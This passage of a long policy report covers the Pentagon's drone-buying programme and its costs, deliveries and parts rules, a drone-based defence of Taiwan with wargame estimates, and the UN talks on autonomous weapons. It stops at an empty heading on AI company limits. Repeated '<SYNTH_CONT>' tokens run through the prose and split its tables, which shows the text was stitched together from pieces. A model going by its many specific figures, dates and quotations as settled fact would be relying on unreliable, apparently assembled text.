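The total is then $357 million, or about $5,950 per drone. It could be higher, because companies can agree to supply more munitions. Neros's order seems to include one munition per drone. At the fixed prices, its 8,000 close-quarters drones, 6,000 long-range drones and 14,000 munitions would cost $100.5 million, and Sacra, an investment research company, puts the order at "over $100 million". If every winner supplied one munition per drone, the 60,000 drones and their munitions would cost $435 million, or $7,250 per drone.

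Even the cheaper American drone costs several times as much as a Ukrainian FPV drone. If it hit its target every time, it would cost $3,500 per hit, not counting the munition. An ordinary Ukrainian pilot with a $500 drone and a 15 per cent hit rate spends about $3,300 per hit. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the American price also covers some spare parts, training, and one set of ground equipment for every 20 drones. But it suggests that better guidance will not make the American drones cheaper per hit than Ukrainian ones unless their makers also cut costs.

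### Late deliveries

The 11 winners of the first Gauntlet shared $150 million and had about five months to deliver. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that on 25 August, more than five months after the competition, the programme's public tracker showed 13,440 drones delivered out of 22,320 ordered. Officials say they ordered 30,000, so the tracker may have left out some orders. Ukraine produces more than 13,440 drones a day.

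Three companies had finished their deliveries: Neros, Griffon Aerospace, and Ukrainian Defense Drones, the American partner of a Ukrainian manufacturer. Neros delivered all 2,400 of its drones in early July and won a bonus order for 2,000 more. Most of the others had delivered about half of their drones, and Perennial, which had replaced another winner, had delivered none. No other company had finished by mid-September, according to Kommersant.

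Roblin thinks the main cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that American law allows in military drones. This is plausible, but the first round's rules were fairly loose. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said "the vast majority" of the first drones probably had Chinese motors. If companies struggled to deliver on time with Chinese motors, the second round will be harder, because it bans them.

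### How many drones in all?

Officials and journalists have given at least four totals for the programme. The second-lowest date and figure in the table come from an interview with Metz in Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026).

| Figure | What it measures | By when | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 | Orders from the first two rounds, some still planned | September 2026 | Metz, June 2026 |
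| Just under 200,000 | Expected orders | February 2027 | Metz, July 2026 |
| Over 200,000 | Target for drones in service | 2027 | War Department, June 2026 |
| About 250,000 | Planned purchases | End of 2027 | Bloomberg, October 2026 |
| About 340,000 | Original target | Two years from the start | US Army, December 2025 |

The current totals are compatible if they describe different stages of the programme. The Pentagon would have to order about 110,000 drones in the third round to get from 90,000 to almost 200,000. That order will probably come after February, because Terrill reports that the round will not begin until spring 2027. Ordering about 50,000 more in the fourth round would bring the total to 250,000.

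It is less clear that the budget is large enough. The first round's $150 million and the second's $357 million to $435 million would leave $515 million to $593 million of the $1.1 billion. At the second round's prices, including munitions, that would buy another 71,000 to 100,000 drones, for a total of 160,000 to 190,000. To reach 250,000, the Pentagon would have to find more money or pay no more than about $3,200 to $3,700 for each remaining drone and its share of the munitions.

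Metz put Ukraine's output at roughly 500,000 FPV drones a month, so the programme's entire purchase of 250,000 equals about two weeks of Ukrainian production. The United States does not need to match a country at war, but it could need even more drones if it fought a large war itself. According to Kommersant, Trent Emeneker, a retired Marine Corps pilot, told Bloomberg that it would then have to make a million a month, which is four times the programme's entire purchase.

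The programme will therefore matter mainly for the surge capacity it creates. Metz argues that getting from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than expanding afterwards. Neros, for example, has moved into a factory roughly 100 times the size of its old one and aims to make a million drones a year by 2028, according to TechRadar. That is four times what the whole programme plans to buy, so Neros would need other customers to sell that many.

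### Stricter rules on parts

American law bans certain Chinese companies and parts from military drones. The programme's own rules are stricter and tighten with each round. The April 2026 version covers 13 groups of parts, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*. The restrictions apply to "covered countries", mainly China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

| Part | Rule from August 2026 | Later rule |
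|---|---|---|
| Motors | Assembly outside covered countries | From February 2027, magnets and windings from outside covered countries too |
| Batteries | Pack assembly outside covered countries | From February 2027, cells from outside covered countries too |
| Flight controllers | Assembly outside covered countries | From August 2027, an American organisation must control the software |

On 23 July the Pentagon revised the rules and added the ultimate goal of "a wholly domestic" supply chain, Mike Stone of Reuters reported. That goal goes much further than avoiding China, because it would eventually exclude parts from allies such as Japan.

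The rules protect the United States from a Chinese supply cut-off like the one that forced Skydio to ration batteries. They also make tampering harder. Inspectors who took apart drones for the Pentagon's Blue List of approved models found counterfeit parts, chips with their markings removed, and about ten software vulnerabilities per model.

But parts from outside China cost more and are harder to get. A spool of optical fibre can cost $100 or $1,000 depending on where it comes from, and when a company asked Burkardt about this, he said he had no clean answer. The rules for February 2027 will be the hardest to meet because they cover magnets and battery cells, two of the parts that Ukrainian manufacturers don't expect to replace soon.

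Strict rules against Chinese parts make sense for the United States, because the Pentagon can wait a few months for drones in peacetime, and drones that depend on those parts would be poor preparation for a war with China. The same rules would be disastrous for Ukraine, which needs drones immediately. A wholly domestic supply chain is harder to justify, because allied factories could provide much of the same security sooner and probably more cheaply, although an ally might keep its parts for itself in a war.

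The Pentagon is more open to foreign expertise than to foreign parts. All six Ukrainian companies it invited to the second Gauntlet had formed or were moving towards joint ventures with American manufacturers, because they have to make their drones in the United States to win future orders. The arrangement gives Ukraine a customer and the United States designs that have already worked in combat.

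### Limits on foreign drones

Military orders alone may not keep American parts makers in business, so the government is also trying to give them more of the civilian market. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it, stopped approving new models of drones and critical drone parts made in any foreign country. The ban exempts models on the Blue List and drones assembled in the United States with at least 65 per cent American parts by value. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended these exemptions until January 2028. It also proposed banning the import and sale of existing foreign models with military uses, such as those with thermal cameras or the ability to fly in swarms. Owners could keep flying the drones they already have.

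The FCC says more than $4 billion has gone into American drone companies and related manufacturers since December. The agency has an interest in presenting its ban as a success, and some of that money probably came because of the Pentagon's drone orders rather than the ban.

In August President Trump issued a proclamation on drone imports, and Roblin mentions heavy new tariffs on Chinese drones. McNabb (2026) reports in *The White House Wants Drone Dominance* that Trump acknowledged that most commercial drones, even those made in the United States, contain critical foreign parts. Until American factories can supply those parts, import limits will raise costs for some of the companies they are supposed to help.

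### A much larger budget request

Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the Trump administration's proposed 2027 defence budget includes about $55 billion for autonomous weapons, of which about $17 billion would buy uncrewed systems, Kommersant reports. The $55 billion is 50 times the budget of Drone Dominance, though it also covers much larger and more expensive systems.

By early December Congress had not approved the $55 billion. Hegseth wanted $50 billion of it to come through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. On 23 November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for it (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). If he is right, most of the money will have to come from somewhere else or wait.

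Congress does not seem opposed to drones as such. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request for priorities that include drones and defences against them. The committee also argues that progress requires steady annual funding, not just one-time infusions of cash. Manufacturers would probably agree, because a company that builds a factory for one large order needs more orders afterwards.

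The Army's plans depend on this money. It aims to increase its purchases from about 50,000 drones a year to at least a million within roughly two years, TechRadar reports. It wants to pay less than $2,000 for each, according to GovConWire's *Neros Awarded $500M Army IDIQ for Archer Attritable Drones*. At that price, a million drones a year would cost up to $2 billion, compared with $4 billion at the average price in the second Gauntlet. If the Army spent all of its contract with Neros, worth up to $500 million over five years, on drones at $2,000 each, it would get at most about 250,000.

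### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. He said Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would link purchasing directly to operations, so that soldiers and engineers could change designs together. Ukrainian brigades and manufacturers already work this way, but under the pressure of daily combat.

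Owen West and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team setting up the command. In a memo of 30 November, they planned to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year, propose a commander by 7 January, and have it operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Without its own legal powers and budget, the command would have a harder time overruling the services.

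The Army is meanwhile creating its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under a 1 October memo (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The two commands could complement each other, with the Army training soldiers and the joint command buying drones, but they could also duplicate each other's work, which is the problem Hegseth wants to solve.

### How much of it is AI?

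The War Department describes the more than 200,000 drones it wants by 2027 as "artificial intelligence-enabled", but its rules for the second Gauntlet did not require AI. The rules listed features that might help a drone win, including software that locks on to a target, automatic target recognition, control of several drones by one person, and the ability to continue a mission after losing contact. A company could enter a drone with none of these, though the Pentagon expected simple, manually flown drones to do worse.

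At least one of the winning drones, Neros's Archer AI, has terminal guidance. If all 14,000 drones in Neros's order have this software, they make up 23 per cent of the second round. Perennial advertises "autonomous engagement", and counting its 8,000 drones would raise the share to 37 per cent. Other winners may well have similar software, which would make the share higher. There is no comparable public count for the first 30,000 drones.

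The tests favour drones with AI guidance, because the drones have to work despite jamming. The Pentagon allows drones with fibre-optic cables but also tests them without the cable, so companies can't rely on fibre alone. AI guidance will therefore probably become standard in later rounds, even if the Pentagon never requires it. It adds little to the price, and the programme's delays so far have come much more from motors and batteries than from software.

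## A war over Taiwan: do the lessons of Ukraine carry over?

American planners discuss a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more than any other war between major powers. China regards the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force, and Xi Jinping expects his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. In autumn 2025, Chinese forces rehearsed a landing more realistically than before, according to The Maritime Executive's *China's Naval Drills Show Growing Focus on Capturing Taiwan* (2026). Cheap drones could probably help Taiwan a great deal in the last few kilometres before its beaches. They would be much less useful to American forces, which would have to travel a long way. No country has yet used drones against a large invasion fleet, so both judgements depend on calculations and war games.

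### How Taiwan differs from Ukraine

Most FPV drones in Ukraine fly less than 25 kilometres from their pilots. The Taiwan Strait is about 170 kilometres wide, so a pilot on a Taiwanese beach could attack an invasion fleet only near the end of its crossing. Even a Shahed could not reach the strait from the American base on Guam, about 2,700 kilometres away.

The targets are also much bigger. A drone that can burn out a truck would do little damage to a warship, though it might break a radar or antenna the ship needs to fight. Wind, salt and waves are hard on small drones, but landing craft need calm water too, so China would probably choose good weather. The largest difference may be control of the air. Russia has never had it over Ukraine, whereas China could fly at least 100 fighter missions every two hours to hunt for launchers on Taiwan, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape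 for Taiwan*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

Pettyjohn and Campbell also list the drones that Taiwan would need. Their figures are specifications for drones it should buy and don't describe those it already has.

| Drone | Range | Payload | Launched from | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range one-way attack drone | At least 300 km | 50–100 kg | Anywhere on Taiwan | Ships 40–80 km out |
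| Drone boat | 750 km | 180 kg of explosives, or small missiles | Either coast | Ships 40–80 km out, aircraft |
| Underwater drone | 100 km | Light torpedo | The shore | Ships deep inside the fleet |
| Heavy multirotor drone | 80 km | 50–100 kg | The shore | Landing craft, by laying mines |
| FPV drone | About 5 km | Small munition | Near the beach | Landing craft, soldiers |
| Interceptor drone | 20 km | 3–5 kg | Near the beach | Other drones |

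Some of these demands go beyond what Ukraine and the United States use now. Taiwan's heavy multirotor drone would need to carry at least three times as much as Ukraine's Vampire bomber and carry it twice as far. The Shahed meets the requirement for a long-range attack drone, but its American copy, LUCAS, has too small a warhead.

### The hellscape idea

The US command in the Pacific first used the word "hellscape" for this kind of defence in August 2023, according to *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a US Naval War College study. The command's head, Admiral Samuel Paparo, made the idea famous in June 2024, when he told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to fill the strait with uncrewed systems "so I can make their lives utterly miserable for a month" (Atlantic Council, *Aquatic Tiger*, 2026). The month would give slower American forces time to arrive.

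Pettyjohn and Campbell think the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States, because drones launched from the island can be small and cheap. They divide the defence into four zones. Between 80 and 40 kilometres from the coast, attack drones, drone boats and underwater drones would damage ships and use up their interceptors. Closer in, mines would slow the landing craft while drones attacked them. FPV drones, rockets and short-range missiles would cover the last two zones, which are the final 5 kilometres of water and the beach. The plan builds on a 2009 proposal by RAND, an American research organisation, for four rings of missiles, mines and short-range weapons. Taiwan could not afford enough missiles, so drones would make up the numbers.

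This defence would depend on AI more than Ukraine's does. China would probably jam the links between Taiwan and its distant drones, so those drones would have to navigate on their own and attack any ship they met. They would be autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, while most Ukrainian drones still attack a target that a pilot has chosen. The software is also less proven at sea. Some guidance systems use landmarks, which open water lacks, and Pettyjohn and Campbell expect that developers may need artificial images to train these systems. China also plans to carry troops on civilian ferries, so the software could not simply spare every civilian ship.

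Pilots could see their targets close to shore, but only briefly. A landing craft at 15 knots takes about 11 minutes to cover the last 5 kilometres, and a fast hovercraft takes less than three. Each pilot could fly only a few drones in that time, so the number of trained crews near the right beach may matter more than the number of drones in storage.

### What one raid might achieve

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate the effect of a raid with 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles. They multiply the number of weapons by four probabilities: that a weapon works, that it gets through and hits, that it hits a ship no other weapon has already hit, and that it disables or sinks that ship.

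Drones: 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 ships

Harpoons: 50 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 7.9 ships

The raid would put about ten ships out of action in a navy with more than 140 major warships. These probabilities are the analysts' assumptions, and halving any one of them for both weapons would halve the result. The calculation also leaves out the fire that drones would draw away from the missiles, which is one of the main reasons to launch them together.

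On these numbers, one Harpoon disables as many ships as 6.3 drones do. At $35,000 each, 6.3 drones cost about $220,000, while a Harpoon costs more than $1 million. But if a drone that could survive jamming and find a ship cost $200,000, 6.3 of them would cost $1.26 million, and most of the drones' cost advantage would disappear.

Even partial losses could ruin an invasion, because the ships have to cross more than once. One estimate is that China's navy can land 19,000 troops in a single trip, compared with the 156,000 that the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy. Suppose that a share q of the ships drops out on each trip before landing its troops, and that China can't replace them. The most troops it could ever land is:

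19,000 × (1 − q) ÷ q

The limit is 171,000 troops with losses of 10 per cent a trip, and about 44,000 with losses of 30 per cent. The true limits would be higher because China could also use ferries and aircraft and repair some of the ships, though ferries need a safe place to unload.

### What the war games found

The most favourable result for drones comes from a 2020 US Air Force wargame that included a swarm of small drones that did not yet exist. TWZ reported the game under the headline *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. David Ochmanek of RAND, which worked with the Air Force on some of its games, has also stressed the importance of uncrewed aircraft in them. One reason, according to a RAND report from the same year, is that hundreds of cheap, networked drones could find the invasion fleet and guide long-range American missiles to it. The drones would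 be valuable mainly as scouts, and the missiles would do most of the damage.

CSIS wargamed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2023), using a basic scenario three times and varying its assumptions in the rest. Every game began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force, after which Chinese ships surrounded the island. The invasion usually failed, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Submarines and air-launched missiles did most of the damage to the Chinese fleet. Taiwan's army also had to slow the landing to give them time to do this, as Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains. Small drones would help most in slowing the landing.

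CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) used a tabletop exercise to explore how each side might use drones. It found that China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan, because it already had a large and varied fleet and would be fighting close to home. American drones would need more range and endurance, so they would cost more. According to O'Donnell's *How Underwater Drones Could Shape a Potential Taiwan-China Conflict* (2024), the exercise also pointed to a larger role for underwater drones. The participants were there to invent new uses for drones, so the exercise is better evidence of what is possible than of what would happen.

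All of these games came before Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan, so none of them tested it.

### Horowitz's proposal for the US Navy

Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, starts with the US Navy's shortage of ships. The Navy had 291 in May 2026 and will probably have 283 in 2027, but it has told Congress it needs 381. The large shipyards are full for years, so Horowitz wants the Navy to buy small drone boats for the hellscape, cheaper cruise missiles, and robotic warships that yacht builders could make.

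His model for the robotic warship is the *Defiant*, a 180-foot test vessel that costs about $25 million without weapons or sensors. It could carry eight missiles. An earlier design with room for a crew had reached $500 million for the first ship. Congress has provided $2.1 billion for robotic warships of this size, which would pay for at most:

$2.1 billion ÷ $25 million = 84 ships, with 672 missile tubes

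Weapons and sensors would reduce that number considerably. The Navy plans to spend $1.6 billion on about 4,500 of the cruise missiles by 2031, or roughly $356,000 each, which is ten times the price of a Shahed.

Horowitz admits that experience with earlier robotic ships leaves doubts about their reliability, especially under jamming and cyberattack. He would use the ships in safer waters first and move them into more dangerous ones as they improved. This is sensible, but the larger ships are therefore unlikely to help much by 2027, though the small drone boats could arrive sooner.

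### Bronk's case against copying Ukraine

Justin Bronk, who studies air power at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks small drones dominate in Ukraine because of unusual conditions. Neither side controls the air, and artillery shells have often been scarce. Both sides also lost many of their best armoured units early in the war, so they attack mainly with small groups of infantry, which are easy targets for drones.

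Bronk argues that even in Ukraine, Russia has taken key positions with glide bombs rather than drones. Russian aircraft drop hundreds of these bombs a week from more than 40 miles behind the front. They weigh between 500 and 3,000 kilograms and can destroy deep shelters that a small drone can't. Casualty figures don't show this, because the weapon that kills the most soldiers may not be the most useful for taking ground.

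American forces would face different problems over Taiwan. Their fighters can fly only 350 to 600 miles from base and return without refuelling, and Chinese missiles threaten the bases and tanker aircraft. Small drones can't extend that range, stop a ballistic missile or catch a fighter at high altitude. Drones with enough range and the right equipment would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. At that price, Bronk sees little difference between them and the cruise missiles and decoys that the United States has had for decades, though too few of them.

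He also points out that China's military focuses on crewed aircraft, warships and missiles, even though China has the world's largest drone industry. Its air force is on course to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. It already has around 60 modern radar aircraft, while the US Air Force has 16 old ones in working order. If the United States spent too much on drones, it could lose its remaining advantage in aircraft and ships.

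Another critic, the retired American general Eric Wesley, argues in *Drones Are Not the Future of War* that drones can't take and hold ground. This is a greater problem for China than for Taiwan, which only has to keep the ground it already holds.

### The case for a mixture

Bronk makes a large exception for Taiwan, which he thinks could benefit greatly from hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones on its beaches. Horowitz wants the US Navy to buy robotic ships and long-range missiles rather than Ukrainian quadcopters. They disagree mainly about how the United States should divide its money.

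Horowitz's best reply is that more money would not produce many extra submarines soon, so some of it may be better spent on factories that can expand faster. American yards build about 1.2 Virginia-class attack submarines a year, while the Navy needs two, plus one larger Columbia-class submarine. The United States has also spent so little on cheap drones that they have hardly competed with fighters for money. That could change if Congress approved anything like the $55 billion proposed for autonomous weapons in 2027, and Bronk's warning would then matter much more.

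China's preference for crewed aircraft is only weak evidence that it expects drones to matter little in a war over Taiwan. Fighters and destroyers take years to build, but China's civilian factories could probably make simple drones within months. It would make sense for China to buy the fighters and destroyers first, even if it expected to use drones as well.

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* recommends affordable long-range drones that the United States can lose in large numbers, along with a few stealthy ones to find targets for missiles. Taiwan's hellscape would need expensive weapons too. Without air defences to keep Chinese fighters away, the crews launching the drones might not survive long. Taiwan has ordered three NASAMS air defence systems for about $690 million, but they are not due until February 2031.

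The United States also needs better defences against drones, whatever it decides about its own. A 2025 CNAS report quoted by Small Wars Journal warns that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces and make them lose a war over Taiwan.

Chinese officials mock the hellscape in public, but Easton finds that many Chinese military experts respect the idea. They suggest laser weapons on ships, better jamming, and attacks on American supply lines to counter it. He concludes that Chinese leaders probably find the idea worrying but doubt that the United States has made it work.

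### Taiwan's drone industry

DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, estimated in 2025 that Taiwan could make only about 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. The government's target is 180,000 a year by 2028, around 20 times as many. The industry's value grew by nearly 80 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but from a very low base.

Taiwanese manufacturers have to avoid Chinese parts. This raises their costs, as it does for American companies, but it is also a selling point. In December 2025 Taiwanese and Polish industry groups signed a memorandum on a "non-China" supply chain. Exports to Europe could keep factories busy between Taiwanese orders, though the memorandum doesn't guarantee any sales.

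The industry's main problem in 2026 was politics. The government wanted a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion over eight years, but the opposition-controlled legislature capped it at NT$780 billion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*). In May, lawmakers removed all funding meant for domestic industry and left only arms purchases (Liao, 2026, *Taiwan revives NT$210 billion drone procurement plan amid industry hopes and concerns*). In June, the government proposed a separate NT$210 billion bill for Taiwanese drones.

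On 27 August the legislature passed the opposition's version instead, with a higher cap of NT$240 billion, or US$7.56 billion (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap (update)*, 2026). But the government will have to negotiate the funding every year, which analysts expect to slow purchases (Focus Taiwan, *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement*, 2026). A company deciding whether to build a factory would probably prefer a smaller sum it could count on.

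If Taiwan spent the full amount evenly over the six years the government planned, it would have about $1.26 billion a year, more than the Pentagon's entire two-year Drone Dominance budget. Divided among 180,000 drones, that is:

$1.26 billion ÷ 180,000 = $7,000 per drone

This is plenty for FPV drones, but the money also has to pay for drone boats and other expensive types. Taiwan's budget is therefore large enough for a serious programme if the legislature releases it.

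Taiwan's armed forces have begun to practise with drones, and in August 2026 units in the south and centre used them to find targets for artillery, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026). Ukraine has used drones this way since early in the war, and the skill is probably easier to learn than the hellscape. In February Pettyjohn and Campbell found that Taiwan's drone training covered mostly basic flying, and that its public plans hardly mentioned drone boats or interceptors. By August Taiwan was speeding up work on aerial drones and drone boats for the strait, according to Semafor's *Taiwan beefs up civil, military defense in drills* (2026).

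### An island has to fight from stock

Ukraine has land borders with friendly countries, so parts and weapons have reached it throughout the war. Taiwan would probably have no such route. In the CSIS invasion games, Chinese ships, aircraft and missiles made Ukrainian-style resupply impossible. Taiwan's factories would also be under attack, and they would need electricity and imported parts. Taiwan's August drills included moving defence production to scattered sites, which might keep some assembly going until parts ran out.

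Three years of production at 10,000 a year would give Taiwan only 30,000 small drones. Ukraine makes that many in little more than a day, at the rate Zelensky gave. Taiwan would need far fewer than Ukraine if the fighting stayed near a few beaches, but Paparo wants to hold China back for a month. American sales add little so far. FlightGlobal reported that the United States has cleared 291 Altius drones and 720 Switchblades for Taiwan, about 1,000 in all.

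CNAS suggests that the United States consider storing its own short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war. This would solve the problem of distance, but China might treat it as a provocation. The drones would also need new software and radios as jamming changed. Even so, Taiwan is less able than other countries to rely on factories instead of stockpiles, because factories are of little use if they can't get parts.

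Drones would be less useful against a blockade alone than against an invasion. Small Wars Journal reports that CSIS ran 21 blockade war games in 2025, ranging from a blockade by Chinese non-military vessels to a wide war that included American attacks on mainland China. In the mildest scenarios, Taiwan's drones could sink the ships blocking its trade, but Taiwan would then have fired first. Drones also can't bring in fuel for the island's 23 million people.

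### Which findings carry over

Ukraine's lessons about short-range fighting on land carry over best to a war over Taiwan, and those about supply carry over worst. Most of the lessons about the sea remain untested.

| Finding from Ukraine | Over Taiwan | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones make it very costly for soldiers to cross open ground | Probably transfers to the beaches | Few beaches suit a large landing, and their exits are narrow |
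| Terminal guidance works despite jamming | Probably transfers near the shore | Pilots can see the target and mark it first |
| Cheap interceptors can stop slow attack drones | Probably transfers | China's slow drones would be just as vulnerable, though its fighters would not |
| Manufacturers can change a design within weeks | Mostly does not transfer | Bombing and blockade would disrupt factories |
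| Allies can send weapons throughout the war | Does not transfer | China could surround the island |
| Drone crews can keep working without control of the air | Untested | China's air force is much stronger than Russia's |
| Drone boats can sink warships | Untested against a large fleet | China's ships would have fighters overhead |

The closest combat evidence on drone boats comes from the Black Sea, where Ukraine used them to sink large Russian warships and, together with anti-ship missiles, to keep Russia's navy out of part of the sea. Ukraine could wait to attack until a ship was exposed, but Taiwan would have to stop hundreds of ships within days, at a time chosen by China. Horowitz hopes that American experience against Iran will show whether such weapons are ready for the Pacific. US forces attacked Iran with sea drones in July 2026, but Iran has no fleet like China's.

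## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Some of the drones in the plans for defending Taiwan would have to find and attack ships with no pilot controlling them. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules and gave themselves two years to write a text, but they did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The talks are about how a weapon chooses its target, so any rules would cover few of the drones now in mass production. Inspectors would struggle to tell which ones, because a drone's targeting often depends on its software.

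### What governments agreed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

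*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the wording became weaker during the week. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30. States will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text. Løvold campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes the same outcome.

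The new talks can start from a report that an expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report includes a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for "control and human judgment", and measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The group cut several stronger provisions from the report at the end of the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the United States and Russia got the group to remove a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The *Post*'s sources said that the two delegations, each with about ten lawyers, proposed changes for roughly 15 hours, too fast for smaller delegations to follow. The group also dropped requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably.

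Official statements support part of this account. At a meeting on 8 September, Brazil, Ireland and Norway said they regretted the loss of the language on predictability and reliability, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes, without naming them.

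### Where governments stand

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans on autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. This position is consistent with what Russia did in November.

The United States was more positive about the talks but wanted them to take longer. It called for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply the laws of war to these weapons. The technical questions are real, but a long timetable would also let the United States develop autonomous weapons for years without new international rules.

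China said the least of the three. It supported "continuous development of rules" and a next step acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding or what they should ban. India opposed stigmatising new technology and wanted the discussions to continue.

Ukraine did not speak in that session. Its defence ministry aims to put AI on every drone at the front, which gives Ukraine a reason to resist strict limits, although most of those drones would probably still attack targets that a pilot had chosen.

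In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate. Sixty-six of them were parties to the convention, just over half of its members. Brazil spoke for 47 states in early September, and Algeria for the African parties. Singapore also hoped for binding rules eventually but warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of making these weapons stayed out.

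### Which drones the rules would cover

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The expert group revised the draft before September, and the group's chair added a declaration on how to interpret the definition. The table applies the December wording to the main kinds of drone.

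| Drone | Who or what chooses the target | Probably covered? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone flown by hand | The pilot | No |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | The pilot, who marks it on the screen | No |
| Basic Shahed | The crew, who enter coordinates before launch | No |
| Drone that can switch from the marked target to another | The pilot at first, then possibly the software | Yes, if it can switch without approval |
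| Drone that searches an area for tanks or ships | The software | Yes |

A drone with terminal guidance and a drone that searches for its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but to tell these two drones apart they would have to examine the software, which the owner could change after the inspection.

Investigators can sometimes learn more after an attack, as they did from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, but only if the software is unencrypted. A rule on traceability, which the expert group also dropped, might have required weapons to record how they chose a target. Such a rule would help less with one-way drones, because they usually destroy their records when they explode, and jamming can stop them from transmitting the records first.

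Frequent updates also make legal review difficult. A government can check whether a new weapon is lawful before using it, but Ukrainian manufacturers change their drones within weeks. The United States and France both said in September that experts still had to settle when a modified weapon needs another review. Reviewers would have to work as fast as the engineers to check every change to target recognition, but if no changes were checked, a drone could pass review as a remotely piloted weapon and become autonomous with its next update.

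### American policy under revision

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires senior officials to review some of them and includes a flow chart for deciding which. Officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and the policy doesn't define the "appropriate" level of human judgment it requires, according to *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders had read an earlier version as a barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all.

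On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the Geneva group adopted its report, but the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of the month. Congress may add its own limits. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

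Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the new version should also cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. Otherwise, each drone could count as an ordinary weapon that follows orders, even if no person chose any of the targets. The change is sensible, and the Geneva definition may need it too.

### Limits set by AI companies

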